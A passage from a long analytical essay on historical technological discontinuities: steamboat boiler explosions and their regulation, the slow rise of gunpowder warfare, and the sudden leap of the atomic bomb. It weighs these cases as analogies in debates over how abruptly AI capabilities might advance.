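| 1846–52 | 12.9 | 158 | 8.2 | 101 | 9.5 |
| 1853–60 | 5.9 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 | 3.0 |

Around 1850, passengers ran less than half the risk per mile that they had in the 1830s. Explosions and deaths were still more numerous than ever, because travel was growing faster than boilers were getting safer. A letter in Scientific American correctly recalled disasters as "constantly on the increase" before the law of 1852.

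### Burke against Langlois and colleagues

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), Burke treats the explosions as the failure of an unregulated system. As Langlois and colleagues summarise him, the deaths and the united efforts of people with technical knowledge slowly wore down the belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Congress then intervened, timidly at first and later effectively. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise credits the laws of 1838 and 1852 with sharply reducing explosions and deaths.

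Langlois and colleagues reply that the system had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. They describe years of small improvements by boatbuilders and mechanics. The most important may have been the "doctor pump". Earlier pumps ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept boiling the water away. This is why most boats exploded at or near a dock. The doctor pump kept feeding the boiler even when the boat was stopped. It came into wide use shortly before 1852, as did glass water gauges and boiler ends made of wrought iron rather than cast iron.

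To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, they fitted an equation to the logarithm of the explosion rate. It includes time, the average age of the boats, how full they were, and a switch that turns on in 1853. The coefficient on the switch is −1.049, which means the explosion rate after the law of 1852 was about 65 percent lower than the other factors would predict (e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35). For deaths, the drop is about 83 percent. A switch at 1848 or 1850 instead had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the doctor pump or the other new equipment explains the drop. A similar switch for the law of 1838 was never significant, so they left it out.

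They also projected the trend from before 1852 forward to estimate what would have happened without the new law. Multiplying their projected rates by the actual travel gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. If the rate had instead stayed at its 1846–52 average, there would have been about 170. If the law caused the whole difference, it saved about 1,000 to 1,500 lives in eight years, at around twelve deaths per explosion. However, the projected rate was falling quickly. If it had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1853 level by about 1864, so on this reading the law brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade.

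This is a serious correction to Burke, because safety was improving before the government acted, even though the death toll was rising. But the "steady" improvement that Langlois and colleagues describe is hard to find in their own numbers. Deaths per person-mile fell only about 12 percent between the first two periods in the table, and they rose by about 30 percent during the 1840s. Most of the fall came in two drops, one after 1838 and one after 1852.

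Part of the apparent trend comes from measuring explosions per person-mile. If a boat carries twice as many passengers and its boiler is just as likely to burst, the rate halves even though the boiler is no safer. Person-miles on the western rivers grew 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, while the tonnage of the boats grew only 18-fold. Longer voyages also lower the rate if boilers mostly explode at docks. Although person-miles are the right measure for a passenger judging the risk of a trip, they are a poor measure of whether engineers had learned to build and run boilers.

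The last column of the table therefore measures explosions against tonnage. This rate fell by about a sixth between the first two periods, by 40 percent after 1838, by only 4 percent through the 1840s, and by two thirds after 1852. Tonnage is a rough measure too, since it ignores how hard people worked the boats. Still, there is little sign in these figures that the explosion rate was already falling toward a safe level.

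It is unclear from the figures whether the 1838 law reduced explosions. They fell from fourteen in 1838 to seven in 1839, and the rate never returned to its old level. Langlois and colleagues give good reasons to think that such a weak law did little, but it is hard to distinguish a single drop in 1839 from a smooth decline over the whole period using their equation. The drop could also have another cause, since Congress acts after unusually bad years and an ordinary year looks good by comparison. Yet even without the *Moselle*, deaths per person-mile fell by more than 60 percent. The law may have contributed if some crews feared its manslaughter clause or began opening the safety valve at stops, as it required.

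Langlois and colleagues also suggest that larger ownership stakes gave owners more reason to supervise their crews. But the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to about 32 percent between 1830 and 1840, before falling to 14 percent by 1860, so larger stakes can't explain the earlier drop.

The timing doesn't favour their closing suggestion that government research may have done more for safety than regulation. The research reached a wide readership only in 1849, and there were sixteen explosions in both 1850 and 1852, close to the record of seventeen. The number fell to five in 1853, the first full year after the new law. It would be fairer to say that the research worked through the law, since the inspectors of 1852 checked for the right things, such as enough water over the flues, and no longer guarded against exploding hydrogen.

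### How good are the figures?

The paper by Langlois and colleagues is a first draft and contains some mistakes. Its mileage for 1830 repeats the figures for 1828. Judging by the years on either side, travel in 1830 was probably about 50% higher, so that year would look less exceptional than it does in their graphs, though still very deadly. They also subtract a number they should have added when testing whether one equation can describe the years both before and after the law. Correcting this lowers their test statistic from 5.31 to about 3.9, which is still above the 2.71 they needed to conclude that something had changed.

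The death counts conflict. Louis Hunter, the historian of the western steamboat, estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Denault's figures for the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened, add up to only about 1,720 from 1825 to 1848. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before that law, but Denault counts only 388 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 1852. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* reported that explosions had killed far fewer people that year than in any other since the law, but in Denault's figures five of the previous seven years had fewer deaths. Counts of explosions are probably more reliable, because a destroyed boat disappears from the shipping registers, while a drowned immigrant's death may never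 have been recorded.

A more basic problem is that the figures stop in 1860, five years before the *Sultana* exploded. An army investigation in 1865 put the number of dead at 1,238, fewer than the 1,500 to 1,800 that Budimir gives, but still more than twice the 578 people killed by all the explosions on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860. If the *Sultana* had exploded in one of those years, there would have been only one more explosion, but even on the army's figure the death rate for the period would have been about 88 per billion person-miles instead of 28, not far below the rate of 101 in the years just before the new inspections. Frequent small accidents give a reasonable measure of how often boilers fail, but the death toll can depend mostly on a single accident that may fall outside the years counted.

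### Boilers on land

The federal laws covered steamboat boilers but not those in factories, mills and laundries, which eventually far outnumbered them. For these other boilers, private inspection came before government regulation. In Britain, from the 1850s, boiler owners could join an association or buy a policy that combined insurance with regular inspection, and Marten's 1866 paper presented inspection as a way to prevent explosions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the arrangement to the United States that year, and its inspectors set high standards for boiler construction, according to the trade magazine Design World.

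An insurer's inspector has the opposite incentive to the inspector who collected five dollars under the law of 1838, because his employer pays if he passes a bad boiler and it bursts. The insurer also inspects thousands of boilers and can learn which designs fail. But insurance affects only the owners who buy it, and an owner who skimps on repairs may well skimp on insurance too. It also covers only the losses named in the policy, which may be much smaller than the losses an explosion causes to people nearby.

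Britain went further in 1882, when Parliament required owners to report boiler explosions and had the Board of Trade investigate them. Most American states had no comparable system. Around 1905, boiler explosions were killing at most a few dozen people a year in Britain and several hundred in the United States. As with the steamboats, nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many boilers each country had and how hard people ran them. But the United States had only about twice as many people, so the number of boilers alone probably doesn't explain a roughly tenfold gap in deaths.

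The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), formed in 1880, published a code for testing boilers in 1884, but nobody had to follow it. After the Grover factory explosion in 1905, the society drew up boiler rules that, according to Design World, became law in Massachusetts in 1908. In 1914 it published the first edition of its Boiler Code, a common set of rules for building boilers that any state could adopt. Manufacturers who had faced different requirements in each state could now build to one design, which gave the industry a reason to want the code. The engineers could also revise the code as they learned more, much as the steamboat inspectors' board had been able to revise its rules since 1871.

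## Did gunpowder change war suddenly?

Gunpowder took far longer to change war than the American boiler code took to arrive, which was more than a century after the first high-pressure engines. The earliest known gunpowder recipe was written in China in 1044, and the first European guns that could bring down strong castle walls appeared nearly four hundred years later, in the 1420s and 1430s. But once those guns existed, castles that had resisted attackers for centuries fell within about a generation.

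### From fire medicine to volley fire

In *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China*, the historian Tonio Andrade (2022) traces gunpowder to Chinese alchemists of the seventh and eighth centuries. They were probably looking for drugs, and the Chinese name for gunpowder, *huo yao*, means "fire medicine". Armies first used it to burn things, tying it to arrows, pheasants and oxen. In the 1120s, both sides fighting over Kaifeng, the Song capital, threw gunpowder bombs with catapults. At the siege of De'an in 1132, the defenders had more than twenty *fire lances*, long bamboo tubes full of powder that each took two people to hold. They used them against the men hauling siege towers up to the wall.

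Soldiers later loaded the tubes with stones and spikes, and found that these did more damage than the flames. In a true gun the ball fits the barrel, so little gas escapes around it. Andrade dates the shift to true guns to the late 1100s and the 1200s. The oldest gun with a firm date, from 1298, has a serial number, so it was almost certainly not the first. By 1380 the Ming dynasty required one infantryman in ten to be a gunner. By 1466 the share was about 30 percent, a level European armies did not reach until the mid-1500s.

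Europeans had a recipe for gunpowder by 1267 and a picture of a cannon by 1326. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, traces their use of guns from siege to siege. At Berwick in 1333, English guns and catapults knocked down houses and churches, but the town held out until its food ran short. Guns spread partly because they were cheap. In 1353, a small one cost a fifth as much as a springald, a machine that shot large bolts. Even around 1400, siege guns did little more than knock in the roofs of towers.

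Rouen held out against the English for nearly six months in 1418–19, and Meaux for seven months in 1421, until hunger ended both sieges. From about 1423, garrisons began to surrender because guns had wrecked their defences. Harfleur resisted an English siege for over three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French after seventeen days in 1449. Comparing these two sieges exaggerates the change, because the English brought a weak set of guns and the French a strong one. Garrisons can also surrender early because morale is low. But Guienne, in south-western France, fell rapidly in 1451 even though its people favoured the English, so guns probably explain a good part of the English collapse.

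By the 1520s builders had countered cannon with the artillery fortress, whose thick earth ramparts absorbed cannonballs instead of shattering. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes how wars then became series of long sieges, often with no clear result. Effective infantry fire came last. In December 1594 Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau wrote to his cousin Maurice about a drill in which each rank of musketeers fired together and then marched to the back to reload. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, traces European volley fire to this letter.

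### Why it took so long

Modern black powder is 75 percent saltpetre. Early recipes used less, partly because saltpetre was the most expensive ingredient. Raw saltpetre contains other salts that draw damp from the air, so makers had to purify it by dissolving and recrystallising it. Dry-mixed powder tended to separate into its ingredients during transport.

Around 1410, makers on the Continent began mixing the powder wet and drying it into grains, a process called *corning*. The grains kept the ingredients mixed, and flame could spread through the gaps between them, which turned the powder into gas much faster. Some master gunners claimed that corned powder was three times as powerful, but it was also more likely to burst the gun. Recipes of the 1410s contain less saltpetre than those of 1400. Rogers thinks this is because the weaker mixture was cheaper and, once corned, still outperformed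 the old powder without bursting the gun.

The guns improved in the same years. In 1400 the barrel of a large siege gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 the ratio was 3 or more. If the gas pushes the ball with an average force F over a distance d, then, ignoring losses, the ball leaves with energy

½mv² = Fd.

Pushing the ball twice as far would double its energy if the force stayed the same. In practice the gain is smaller, because the pressure drops as the gas expands. Longer barrels also sped up loading. Crews of the short guns had to wedge the ball in place, seal it with wet mud and wait for the mud to dry. One gunner who managed three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome, because people thought he was in league with the devil. A longer barrel still worked if some gas leaked, so crews stopped using the mud.

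Smiths built these barrels from iron staves and shrank hot hoops around them, as coopers do with casks. Better smelting and more experienced smiths cut the price of cannon by about a third. Cast bronze guns and two-wheeled carriages spread between the 1450s and the 1470s. *Late Medieval Divergences* (2021) dates the classic form of the gun to about the 1480s, after which it changed little for three centuries.

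Rulers also had to find the money for artillery. One shot from a sixteenth-century cannon cost about as much as a foot soldier earned in a month. Rogers describes a loop in which a king with siege guns could subdue outlying provinces, tax them and buy more guns. The process was self-reinforcing, like the burning of powder, but slow. He cites an estimate that the tax revenue of western European governments doubled per head, in real terms, between 1450 and 1500, or grew about 1.4 percent a year.

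Early handguns were slow to load, so gunners needed drill to keep up a steady fire, and only standing armies could provide it. China had standing armies and a tradition of drill. Its soldiers had long taken turns shooting crossbows, and the first clear evidence that they did the same with guns comes from the late fourteenth century, about two hundred years before Willem Lodewijk's letter.

Chinese gunsmiths, however, had little reason to build big guns. European walls were mostly stone and 1.5 to 3 metres thick, while Chinese city walls had a core of rammed earth and were generally ten to twenty metres thick at the base. British officers who looked at Beijing's outer walls in 1860 doubted that even their artillery could batter them down. Andrade thinks these walls are probably why Chinese guns stayed small until European artillery arrived in the sixteenth century.

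### What historians count as sudden

Michael Roberts made the idea of a "military revolution" famous in a 1955 lecture in Belfast. He placed it between 1560 and 1660, when firepower replaced the lance and pike, some states' armies grew tenfold, and war became a heavier burden on society. In his view, a revolution could take a hundred years if it changed enough.

Geoffrey Parker's 1988 book extended the period to 1500–1800 and added artillery fortresses, warships and overseas conquest. Critics objected that three centuries was too long for a revolution. Parker now describes shorter bursts of change: guns that broke walls in the 1430s, fortresses that withstood them in the 1520s, larger armies in the 1540s and volley fire in the 1590s. He thinks these changes came together at the battle of Lützen in 1632, where a Swedish-led army fought the forces of the Holy Roman Emperor.

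Parker borrows a test from the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, which is whether a commander from an earlier war could have understood a later battlefield. He argues that commanders of the 1550s would have understood the early campaigns of the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, but would have struggled at Lützen. He thinks those who fought at Lützen could have made sense of the Western Front in 1914. The test helps separate new ideas from better equipment, but nobody can actually run it, so historians have to guess what a past commander would have failed to understand.

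Clifford Rogers sets a stricter limit, requiring a reversal within one long human life. He finds four such revolutions in European land warfare between 1300 and 1800. In the earliest, English archers and Swiss pikemen ended the dominance of mounted knights without relying on gunpowder. Rogers compares the pattern to *punctuated equilibrium*, a theory in biology that species change little for long periods and then rapidly in short bursts. Cannon improved gradually for a century and then very fast between about 1410 and 1430.

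Andrade sets no such time limit, but he starts the history earlier, in China. This lengthens the preparation before the walls fell to about four centuries, compared with about one if the count starts with the European cannon of 1326. He also dates China's decline much later than many historians have. According to Imperial & Global Forum's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), he finds a small gap in the late 1400s, when Europeans introduced the classic gun, and a "Great Military Divergence" only from the mid-eighteenth century. Britain easily defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, almost eight hundred years after the recipe of 1044. *Tonio Andrade, The Gunpowder Age*, a review of his book, reports part of his explanation, that a long peace had left China out of practice at fighting.

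### Different measures, different answers

| Measure | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Power of gunpowder in a gun | Perhaps threefold, if the gunners were right | Mostly 1410–20 |
| Heaviest stone balls that Rogers lists | From about 100 pounds to over 1,500 | 1375 to about 1420 |
| Sieges of strong places in France | From months to weeks | Early 1420s to about 1450 |
| Land claimed by western European states | From under a tenth of the world's habitable land to just over a third | 1500 to 1775 |

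Corning came closest to a sudden jump in gunpowder's performance. But gunners could use only part of the extra power, and a pound of powder contained about as much chemical energy as before.

The outcome of sieges changed more abruptly than the guns did. Castle walls stayed roughly as strong while guns gradually became powerful enough to breach them. Once gunners could open a breach before the garrison ran out of food, a siege that would have lasted six months could end in two weeks. The self-heating heap also ignites when two smooth curves cross. A chart of barrel lengths might show nothing remarkable in 1430, even though sieges could now end much sooner.

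People attacked with guns saw even less of the gradual build-up. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain, with about 180 siege guns, took the strongholds of Granada in ten years, from 1482 to 1492, after those places had held out for centuries. When the French invaded Italy in 1494, their guns did in hours what had taken Italian armies days. Granada and the Italian states already had guns, so the shock came from meeting better ones in large numbers. The Mohawk warriors whom the French explorer Samuel de Champlain shot at in 1609 had probably never faced a gun, so they met the result of centuries of development all at once.

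Such shocks did not necessarily create a lasting lead. By the 1640s the Mohawk had hundreds of guns, mostly from Dutch traders. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus used volley fire to win at Breitenfeld in September 1631, and his enemies used it against him at Lützen fourteen months later. Parker also cites an Ottoman chronicle that describes the sultan's infantry firing rank by rank in 1595. His strongest evidence for a decisive lead is the growth of Europe's overseas empires, but that took 275 years and, by his own account, depended on ships and fortresses as well as guns.

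### Delft, 1654

Gunpowder could also do great harm suddenly without any new invention. On 12 October 1654, a powder store in a former convent blew up inside the walls of Delft, in the Netherlands. It held about 40 tonnes of gunpowder. People heard the blast more than 70 miles away, according to the National Gallery's *A View of Delft after the Explosion of 1654*. The explosion flattened a large part of the city and killed the painter Carel Fabritius.

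Douglas writes in *The Delft Thunderclap of 1654* that the cause is unknown, though the keeper had gone in with a visitor about half an hour before the explosion. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Delft Thunderclap* attributes the explosion to an inspector with a lantern. The death toll is uncertain too. The National Gallery thinks hundreds must have died but that no records survive, while Lens on Leeuwenhoek gives a hundred dead in its text and 1,200 in its headline.

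The explosion was clearly a harm jump for Delft. It may not have been one for gunpowder as a whole, since an arsenal explosion at Yangzhou in China had killed about a hundred people in 1280. The powder in the convent was ordinary, but there was a lot of it. The largest siege guns used more than a hundred pounds per shot, and the store could have supplied them for over 800 shots. Someone could have foreseen the danger by checking what was in the convent, but not by tracking improvements in weapons. The authorities later built a new magazine outside the city.

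### The "third revolution in warfare"

People arguing about AI now often list gunpowder as the first of three revolutions in warfare. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures, repeats a description of these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, "after gunpowder and nuclear arms". According to DW's *Technologies that revolutionized warfare*, more than a hundred experts wrote to the United Nations that such weapons could become the third revolution.

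This may be a fair claim about importance, but it doesn't tell us how quickly the changes happened. It took about four centuries before gunpowder could bring down strong castle walls, while physicists built a working bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The numbering is also arbitrary, since Rogers counts four revolutions on land before 1800.

The letter's main argument is instead that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and everywhere, because they need no expensive or scarce raw materials. If so, they would avoid one of the main things that slowed gunpowder down in western Europe, where saltpetre was expensive and scarce. But armies would still need to learn how to use the weapons well. The signatories thought deployment was feasible within years, but European armies had guns for more than 250 years before they worked out how to fire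 them in volleys.

### Would a Gunpowder Safety Committee have helped?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a commenter called Dionysus uses gunpowder to argue against worrying about far more powerful AI. He imagines an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees that gunpowder weapons keep improving, predicts that they will one day destroy whole cities, and calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The engineer is right that such weapons will come, but they will use uranium, which nobody has discovered yet, so his committee can do nothing useful about them. A more sensible colleague tells him to worry about Ottoman cannon instead.

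Dionysus is right about the technology. Gunpowder gets its energy from chemical reactions, so no improvement to the recipe could have turned it into a nuclear explosive. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun with a modern propellant to fire one piece of uranium at another, but gunmakers could have kept improving barrels indefinitely without learning that uranium nuclei split.

The objection applies to AI only if dangerous AI would require a discovery as foreign to present methods as fission was to gunpowder. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that people should prepare for later AI problems if those will differ from today's as Ottoman cannon differed from noisy fireworks, but that preparation looks pointless if they will differ as nuclear weapons differed from cannon. He expects a fairly straight path from present methods, because researchers have applied the same general kind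 of learning program to board games, essays and pictures. The history of gunpowder can't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about how AI works.

The committee would also have been of some use if it had looked only fifty years ahead. Ottoman cannon battered the walls of Constantinople in 1453, and the city fell. A committee could have worked on strengthening those walls and advised people not to keep forty tonnes of powder in the middle of a town.

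## How sudden was the atomic bomb?

The powder store at Delft held about 40 tonnes of gunpowder. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, weighed less than five tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. No chemical explosive of the same weight came close to that. But scientists had by then been speculating about atomic energy for forty years, and the first atomic bombs were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary ones. People still argue about whether the American monopoly could have been decisive.

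### Energy per kilogram

An explosive's *relative effectiveness factor* is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of the explosive's mass, so TNT has a factor of 1. Grace points out that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive with a factor as high as 2. The highest factor was 4,500 by 1945 and about 5 million by 1960.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* converts the leap of 1945 into years of earlier progress and gets about 7,000. The group assumes that explosives had been improving by a fixed percentage a year, from gunpowder in about 800 to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, in 1942. Reference tables put gunpowder at about 0.5 and hexanitrobenzene at about 1.8. The growth rate is then

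ln(1.8 / 0.5) / 1,142 ≈ 0.00112,

or 0.11 percent a year, which doubles the strength of explosives roughly every 620 years. At that rate, going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes

ln(4,500 / 1.8) / 0.00112 ≈ 7,000 years.

Gunpowder largely determines this trend because it is so much older than the other explosives. Repeating the calculation with other starting points shows how much the trend depends on gunpowder.

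| Start of the trend | Growth per year | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder, about 800 | 0.11% | 7,000 |
| Gunpowder, from the recipe of 1044 | 0.14% | 5,500 |
| Nitroglycerine, 1847 | 0.19% | 4,100 |
| TNT, 1863 | 0.74% | 1,050 |

AI Impacts likewise reports a jump of over 3,000 years when it leaves gunpowder out. Starting from TNT isn't quite fair, since nitroglycerine was older and stronger, but doing so still gives a jump of a thousand years. If explosives had instead improved by a fixed amount each year since 800, they would have needed about four million years to reach 4,500.

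These figures are large partly because explosives had improved so slowly. In a technology that doubles every two years, the same 2,500-fold leap would equal only about 23 years of progress. The earlier progress was also uneven. A pound of gunpowder held about as much energy in 1800 as it had centuries before, and then came nitroglycerine, which was about three times as strong. That was probably a large jump too, but AI Impacts looked only for the one in 1945.

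The group weighed the whole nuclear bomb, including its casing, but only the explosive material in the conventional ones, which it says modestly understates the jump. Counting only Fat Man's plutonium, about six kilograms, would give a score of over 3 million and a much larger jump of about 13,000 years. But the plutonium couldn't have exploded without the tonnes of ordinary explosive that squeezed it, so weighing the whole bomb is fairer.

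### Where the jump came from

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, looks to physics to explain the bomb's suddenness. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear reactions rearrange the nuclei, which a much stronger force holds together. She compares how much energy different materials store.

| Material | Kind of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
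| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44 |
| Hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Nuclear | 584,000 |
| Uranium | Nuclear | 80,600,000 |

The weakest nuclear source on her list, tritium, stores about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical source, hydrogen, with no source in between.

A gap between materials doesn't have to produce a gap between weapons. Fat Man released about 20,000 megajoules per kilogram of its total weight, which falls inside the gap between materials. Engineers could in principle have started with a nuclear bomb so inefficient that it barely beat TNT, then improved it year by year. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which can go much faster than piston-engined cars, although the first ones to outpace them were only a little faster.

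She thinks bombs were different because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, so a feeble first bomb was "basically out". A reader objected that small nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made with poor plutonium can blow itself apart early and yield less than a kiloton, and the American Davy Crockett, a later battlefield weapon, yielded about 10 tons. But the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still about 400 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. If a bomb as heavy as Fat Man had fizzled at 500 tons, it would still have been about 100 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, which is more than 3,000 years of progress on AI Impacts' trend.

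Grace's main point is that the atomic bomb involved two discontinuities. One was the jump in the power of explosives between 1940 and 1945. The other happens inside a single pile or bomb, when the multiplication factor k passes 1 and the reaction runs away. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI only to the runaway reaction. The jump in power came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between the two.

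A runaway chain reaction and a jump in technological capability can each occur without the other. Gunpowder also explodes by a chain reaction, yet the first guns were worse than crossbows. AI Impacts notes that nuclear fuel stores enormously more energy than chemical fuel. A power station can draw on that energy without a runaway reaction by holding k at 1.

The short timeline also limits how much of the jump critical mass can explain. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weak bombs had been possible, and engineers had improved them smoothly from the strength of TNT over those seven years, each year would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

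Grace's two essays differ slightly here, since the later one treats critical mass as part of the reason weak bombs were ruled out. The essays are consistent if the threshold ruled out bombs of intermediate power, while the energy gap determined how powerful the first bombs would be. A chemical explosive with a critical mass would also have no weak version, but it would be no stronger than other chemical explosives.

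### What the bombs cost

AI Impacts also compared explosives by their cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

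On these figures, the first atomic bombs were not cheap for their explosive power. The evidence is thin, as AI Impacts says. The figure of $16,800 per ton comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki mission. Shortly before take-off, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney guessed about $25 million. AI Impacts converted this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divided it by 20,000 tons.

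The average figure spreads the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, over the nine bombs made by the end of the 1946 tests. It puts that cost at about $20 billion. Using another estimate, $26 billion, would raise the average to $144,000 a ton. About 90 percent of the money went on factories and on producing fissile material, and the factories kept running after the war. The $20 billion would come to only $10,000 a ton if spread over a hundred bombs of the same size.

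The price of TNT is no more certain. AI Impacts took it from congressional hearings and adjusted it for inflation from 1920, but the hearings it cites concern a 1918 bill. Adjusting from 1918 gives nearly $14,000 a ton. The price also covers only the explosive, while the figures for atomic bombs cover the whole weapon. The marginal costs may therefore have been about equal.

Tons of TNT are also a poor measure of destruction. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows with the energy to the power of two thirds. A bomb of 20,000 tons therefore flattens only about 740 times the area that a one-ton bomb does. Comparing bombs by tonnage exaggerates the atomic bomb's blast damage, but fire and radiation also killed many people.

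In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compares costs per death. He assumes that firebombing cost about $10,000 per death, a figure he marks as uncertain, and that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. He concludes that the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing even counting the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. His death toll is plausible for Hiroshima but too high for Nagasaki by most estimates.

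Firebombing had already killed people on a scale similar to the atomic bomb. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft do comparable damage. Neither dollars per ton nor dollars per death reflects that change, and a reader of Christiano's essay proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target.

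Grace suggests that the atomic bomb, despite its power, cost about as much as older weapons because the United States was in a hurry. To save time, the Manhattan Project enriched uranium by several methods at once, which took around half the budget. Other countries later built bombs for much less. If a government in a hurry keeps paying for speed until the new weapon is no better value than the old one, the two will cost about the same however good the new one is. She calls this speculative. If it is right, the similar costs in 1945 are little evidence that progress in cost was gradual.

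### Was a four-year lead decisive?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Christiano's best guess is that this four-year lead was a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead probably wouldn't have been. He thinks a lead in any other technology would need to be much longer to be decisive. He asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

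Several readers replied that the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with the bombs it had. One put the 1948 stockpile at under a hundred, and another at barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. Declassified government figures give 13 bombs for 1947 and about 50 for 1948. The bombs were so heavy that only large, slow aircraft could carry them, and by the late 1940s those aircraft would have had to get past jet fighters. Soviet nuclear sites were scattered and secret, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe.

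The production figures weaken Christiano's estimate in another way. Four years passed between the first American and Soviet tests, but the United States had no more than about 50 bombs for the first three and a half of them, so its lead in having a large arsenal was much shorter than its lead in invention. The reader who made the point about production added that software is different, because people can copy it as soon as it is written.

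One defender of Christiano's view answered that the stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to fight. If it had kept its factories and air force on a war footing, it would have had more working bombs. The defender also argued that destroying Moscow and the main arms factories might have forced the Soviet Union to surrender, without flattening the whole country. On this view, even a dozen well-maintained bombs would have been enough in 1948.

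Neither side can settle the matter, because the United States never attacked the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly. The monopoly shows that a country can hold a four-year lead without overpowering its rival, but not that an attack would have failed. Some people called for an attack. In a passage quoted under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the mathematician John von Neumann asks why anyone would wait until five o'clock to attack rather than one o'clock. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview with two security analysts, ethical, political and normative constraints kept the United States from attacking.

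American leaders also didn't know they had only four years. Some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. To act on a short lead, a country has to know roughly when it will end, and a government that believes it has fifteen years of safety has little reason to risk a war in the third year.

To overpower all rivals, the United States would also have had to stop every other country from building a bomb, indefinitely. One reader doubted that American intelligence was good enough for that. The CIA wrote in 1968 that Israel might start a weapons programme within several years, but according to this reader, Israel had already built a bomb in 1966.

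Another objection is that nuclear weapons may not have been special. One reader argues that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War. That may overstate the value of any single technology, but aircraft did improve greatly between 1940 and 1944. A short lead may matter most when the technology is improving quickly and the countries are already at war.

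### Who saw it coming?

Speculation about atomic weapons is much older than the discovery of fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace it to the first years of the twentieth century. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells wrote a novel about atomic bombs just before the First World War. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. They were right that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, but nobody knew how to release it.

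Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of atomic power at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. How wrong he was depends on which report of the speech is accurate. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, reports that he called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine", without qualification. Badash and colleagues quote him as limiting his claim to the methods and knowledge of the time. According to his biographer, he added that commercial use would probably never be possible.

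Rutherford had a good reason for doubt. Two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released a lot of energy. But nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr among the physicists who shared his doubts. Rutherford was right about protons, but his laboratory had discovered the neutron the year before, and a neutron can enter a nucleus easily because it has no electric charge.

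On another occasion, Rutherford reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth. In 1972 French scientists found that it had happened about two billion years earlier, when uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, sustained chain reactions.

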